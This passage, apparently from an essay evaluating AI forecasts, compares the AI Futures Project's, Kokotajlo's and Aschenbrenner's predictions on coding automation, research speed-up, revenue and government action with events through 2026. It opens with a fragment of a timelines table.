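| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A smaller boost to research from AI before full automation of coding |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons and strong new models |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed-up and revenue |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

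The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. In April the group listed four reasons for moving its dates earlier, all about measurements of AI. For instance, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

By August the changes were small, but the uncertainty remained very large. Lifland and colleagues published a range for each forecaster. Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030.

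The November change rests mostly on one report. METR's estimates for Anthropic, a 1.9-fold pace of progress with AI causing about 80% of the acceleration, imply a contribution from AI of

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

If algorithms account for half of progress, as the project assumes, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). In *AI 2027* the figure for the end of 2026 was 1.9. Lifland and colleagues calculate that reality is five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

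Even under the group's most aggressive August settings, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance, so the revision corrected a mistake about a technical driver.

The group then reran its model and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's figure. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That date comes from a small, extreme part of the original simulations, so it deserves less trust than the dates from the group's simpler methods. Extrapolating the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments gives the second half of 2027, and extrapolating staff estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

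METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, which puts AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.6. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February 2026, the speed-up of research was well behind schedule, partly because they had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that by their own figures it had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Within the year, the speed-up went from being the scenario's weakest prediction to running five months ahead of schedule. Some of that change is real acceleration, but part of it must come from how poorly anyone can measure research speed-up.

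Policy and economics played little part in any of these revisions. The clearest economic contribution came in 2025, when slower projected growth in compute and staff added about one year to a five-year delay. In 2026 the group used revenue as evidence of how capable and useful AI had become. In April it mentioned that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, but it did not use that figure to estimate how much more compute Anthropic could buy.

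The group never revised its dates because of a law, an election or a government order. In June the American government ordered the withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models, and in August the group's dates were slightly earlier. That could be reasonable, since the order hardly slowed research. But in August the group also decided to forecast only what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically possible. Since then, a new law could change the dates only if it changed what was technically possible.

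### Revenue, use and the economy

*AI 2027* overestimated how fast AI would progress and underestimated how much revenue it would bring in. The largest company's revenue in September 2026 was about 1.7 times the scenario's projection, although AI was progressing at only 70 to 90% of the projected pace. Customers therefore spent more on weaker AI than the forecasters had assumed. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the leading company to reach $55 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, and Anthropic had passed that by September.

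Other forecasts were also too low. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast of AI companies' combined revenue was about half the actual figure. Only the most recent forecasts may be too high. Todd expected the leading companies to earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, but he now thinks that may be too much. In August, Lifland and colleagues expected the leading company's revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, while Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate of 4.7-fold a year in the third quarter.

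These results do not support the idea that technical forecasters overestimate how quickly people take up AI. Interviewing Kokotajlo for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress underestimate how slowly things happen in the physical world. Kokotajlo replied that in his 2021 scenario he had, if anything, underestimated the use of AI.

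Collier's point fits Kokotajlo's forecast about chips better. Kokotajlo expected new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but builders fell behind and the shortage got worse. He conceded that he had overestimated how quickly companies would build the factories. He also expected companies not to train much larger models in 2024, but some did, so he had underestimated what they would spend. Both errors were about economic drivers.

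The forecasts of economic effects look more accurate, but their success is weaker evidence. Kokotajlo correctly predicted in 2021 that AI products, which he compared with the internet, would not have sped up world growth by 2026. Todd and most of the panel were also right to expect no large effect on output or employment by now. But a forecast that nothing large will happen soon is usually right, which is why the no-change formula did so well in the 2022 tournament. People who expect explosive economic growth in the 2030s and people who expect slow change over decades both predicted little economic effect by 2026, so the result doesn't favor either view.

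*AI 2027* also forecast that the job market for junior programmers would be in turmoil by late 2026. Employment among young programmers has fallen since 2022, which gives the forecast some support, though AI may not be the only cause. The scenario's large economic effects come in 2027 and later, so nobody can check them yet.

The panel's expectations of AI's social importance have risen only slightly as its capabilities have grown. The Forecasting Research Institute asks members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by Silver, where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average expert's rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. During those months, AI passed several of the same people's forecasts years early. They may be treating capability and social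 effects as separate questions, which is sensible, or they may be updating too slowly again.

### What forecasters expected of governments

The last years of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario contain more politics than technology, and the political parts have proved the least accurate. He did foresee a contest over chips between the United States and China, with export controls and tariffs, when few others did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the controls came in 2022, two years earlier than he predicted.

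His largest political forecast was that by 2026, companies, parties and governments would use AI propaganda so effectively that the internet would split into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia, each with its own censorship. Americans did spread across rival social networks, but nothing like this split occurred.

Kokotajlo explains that in 2021 large technology companies seemed to him to favour the left in what they removed from their platforms, and he assumed they would continue and would use AI to do it better. Instead, the companies moderated less, and some of their owners backed Donald Trump. He had therefore included a political driver, but wrongly expected its trend to continue. His technical forecasts were more accurate. He described chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, and teams of AI agents that check each other's work,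 though he told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

He also wrote that the American government and many other Western governments would be "gears-locked", too divided to act. That may describe legislatures fairly well, but he did not account for what the American executive branch could do alone. In 2026 it issued an export-control order that cut off every customer's access to two models.

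*AI 2027* did better on the broad outline of the rivalry between the United States and China. Lifland and colleagues judge that China's leading company is still roughly six months behind, as predicted, and that 12% remains a reasonable estimate of China's share of AI compute. The scenario put the gap between leading American companies at three to nine months, but it is closer to zero to two. The largest measured error was in public attention to AI, as a survey of how much people think about AI has not shown the predicted rise.

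The scenario was mostly wrong about what governments would do in 2026. China had not pooled its AI projects by August. In the story, the Defense Department greatly expands its contracts with the leading company in late 2026, but the real department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Astral Codex Ten credits the project with predicting "something like the fight over Fable", which is generous. The nearest event in the story is the debate about nationalisation in February 2027, which ends only in new security requirements for a military contract, without anyone taking a model away from its customers.

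The June order, though limited, came before the automated research engineer, which the project had expected first. Officials were reacting to a new model's hacking abilities, which also worried officials in the scenario. The forecasters were right about the motive but wrong about the timing and the policy instrument.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his major predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one is that freely downloadable models would fall behind. His argument for a secret American project depends on this prediction, because a government gains less by guarding its best models if anyone can download something nearly as good a few months later.

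### Whether technical forecasters earned trust

Most forecasts of AI capabilities since 2021 have been too slow, and the forecasters who extended the technical trends most boldly came closest. This counts against a general bias towards technical optimism, since forecasters who relied too much on rising compute and better algorithms should have predicted faster progress than occurred. Even *AI 2027*, which did predict progress that was too fast, was closer on capability than most surveys of researchers.

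Five years is a short time, though, and all of these forecasts covered the same investment boom. No war interrupted the supply of chips and no crash cut off funding, so ignoring such events did not make the forecasts less accurate. Some forecasts may have been too low because AI companies raised more money than many people thought possible in 2021. Unexpected investment probably doesn't explain the errors on capability in *AI 2027*, since Lifland and Kokotajlo found that compute had grown at roughly the scenario's pace.

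The technical forecasters did worse on the other targets. They underestimated revenue, as nearly everyone did, and their forecasts of small economic effects were too easy to earn much credit. Their political forecasts were the weakest, but there is no comparison group for these, because superforecasters were not asked in the surveys whether a government would withdraw a model in 2026 or whether China would merge its AI projects. Superforecasters might have done no better. A fair test would ask both groups in advance for probabilities on such questions.

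Accuracy in one area does not reliably carry over to another. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, so those who best forecast the next three years disagreed about the rest of the century as much as everyone else did.
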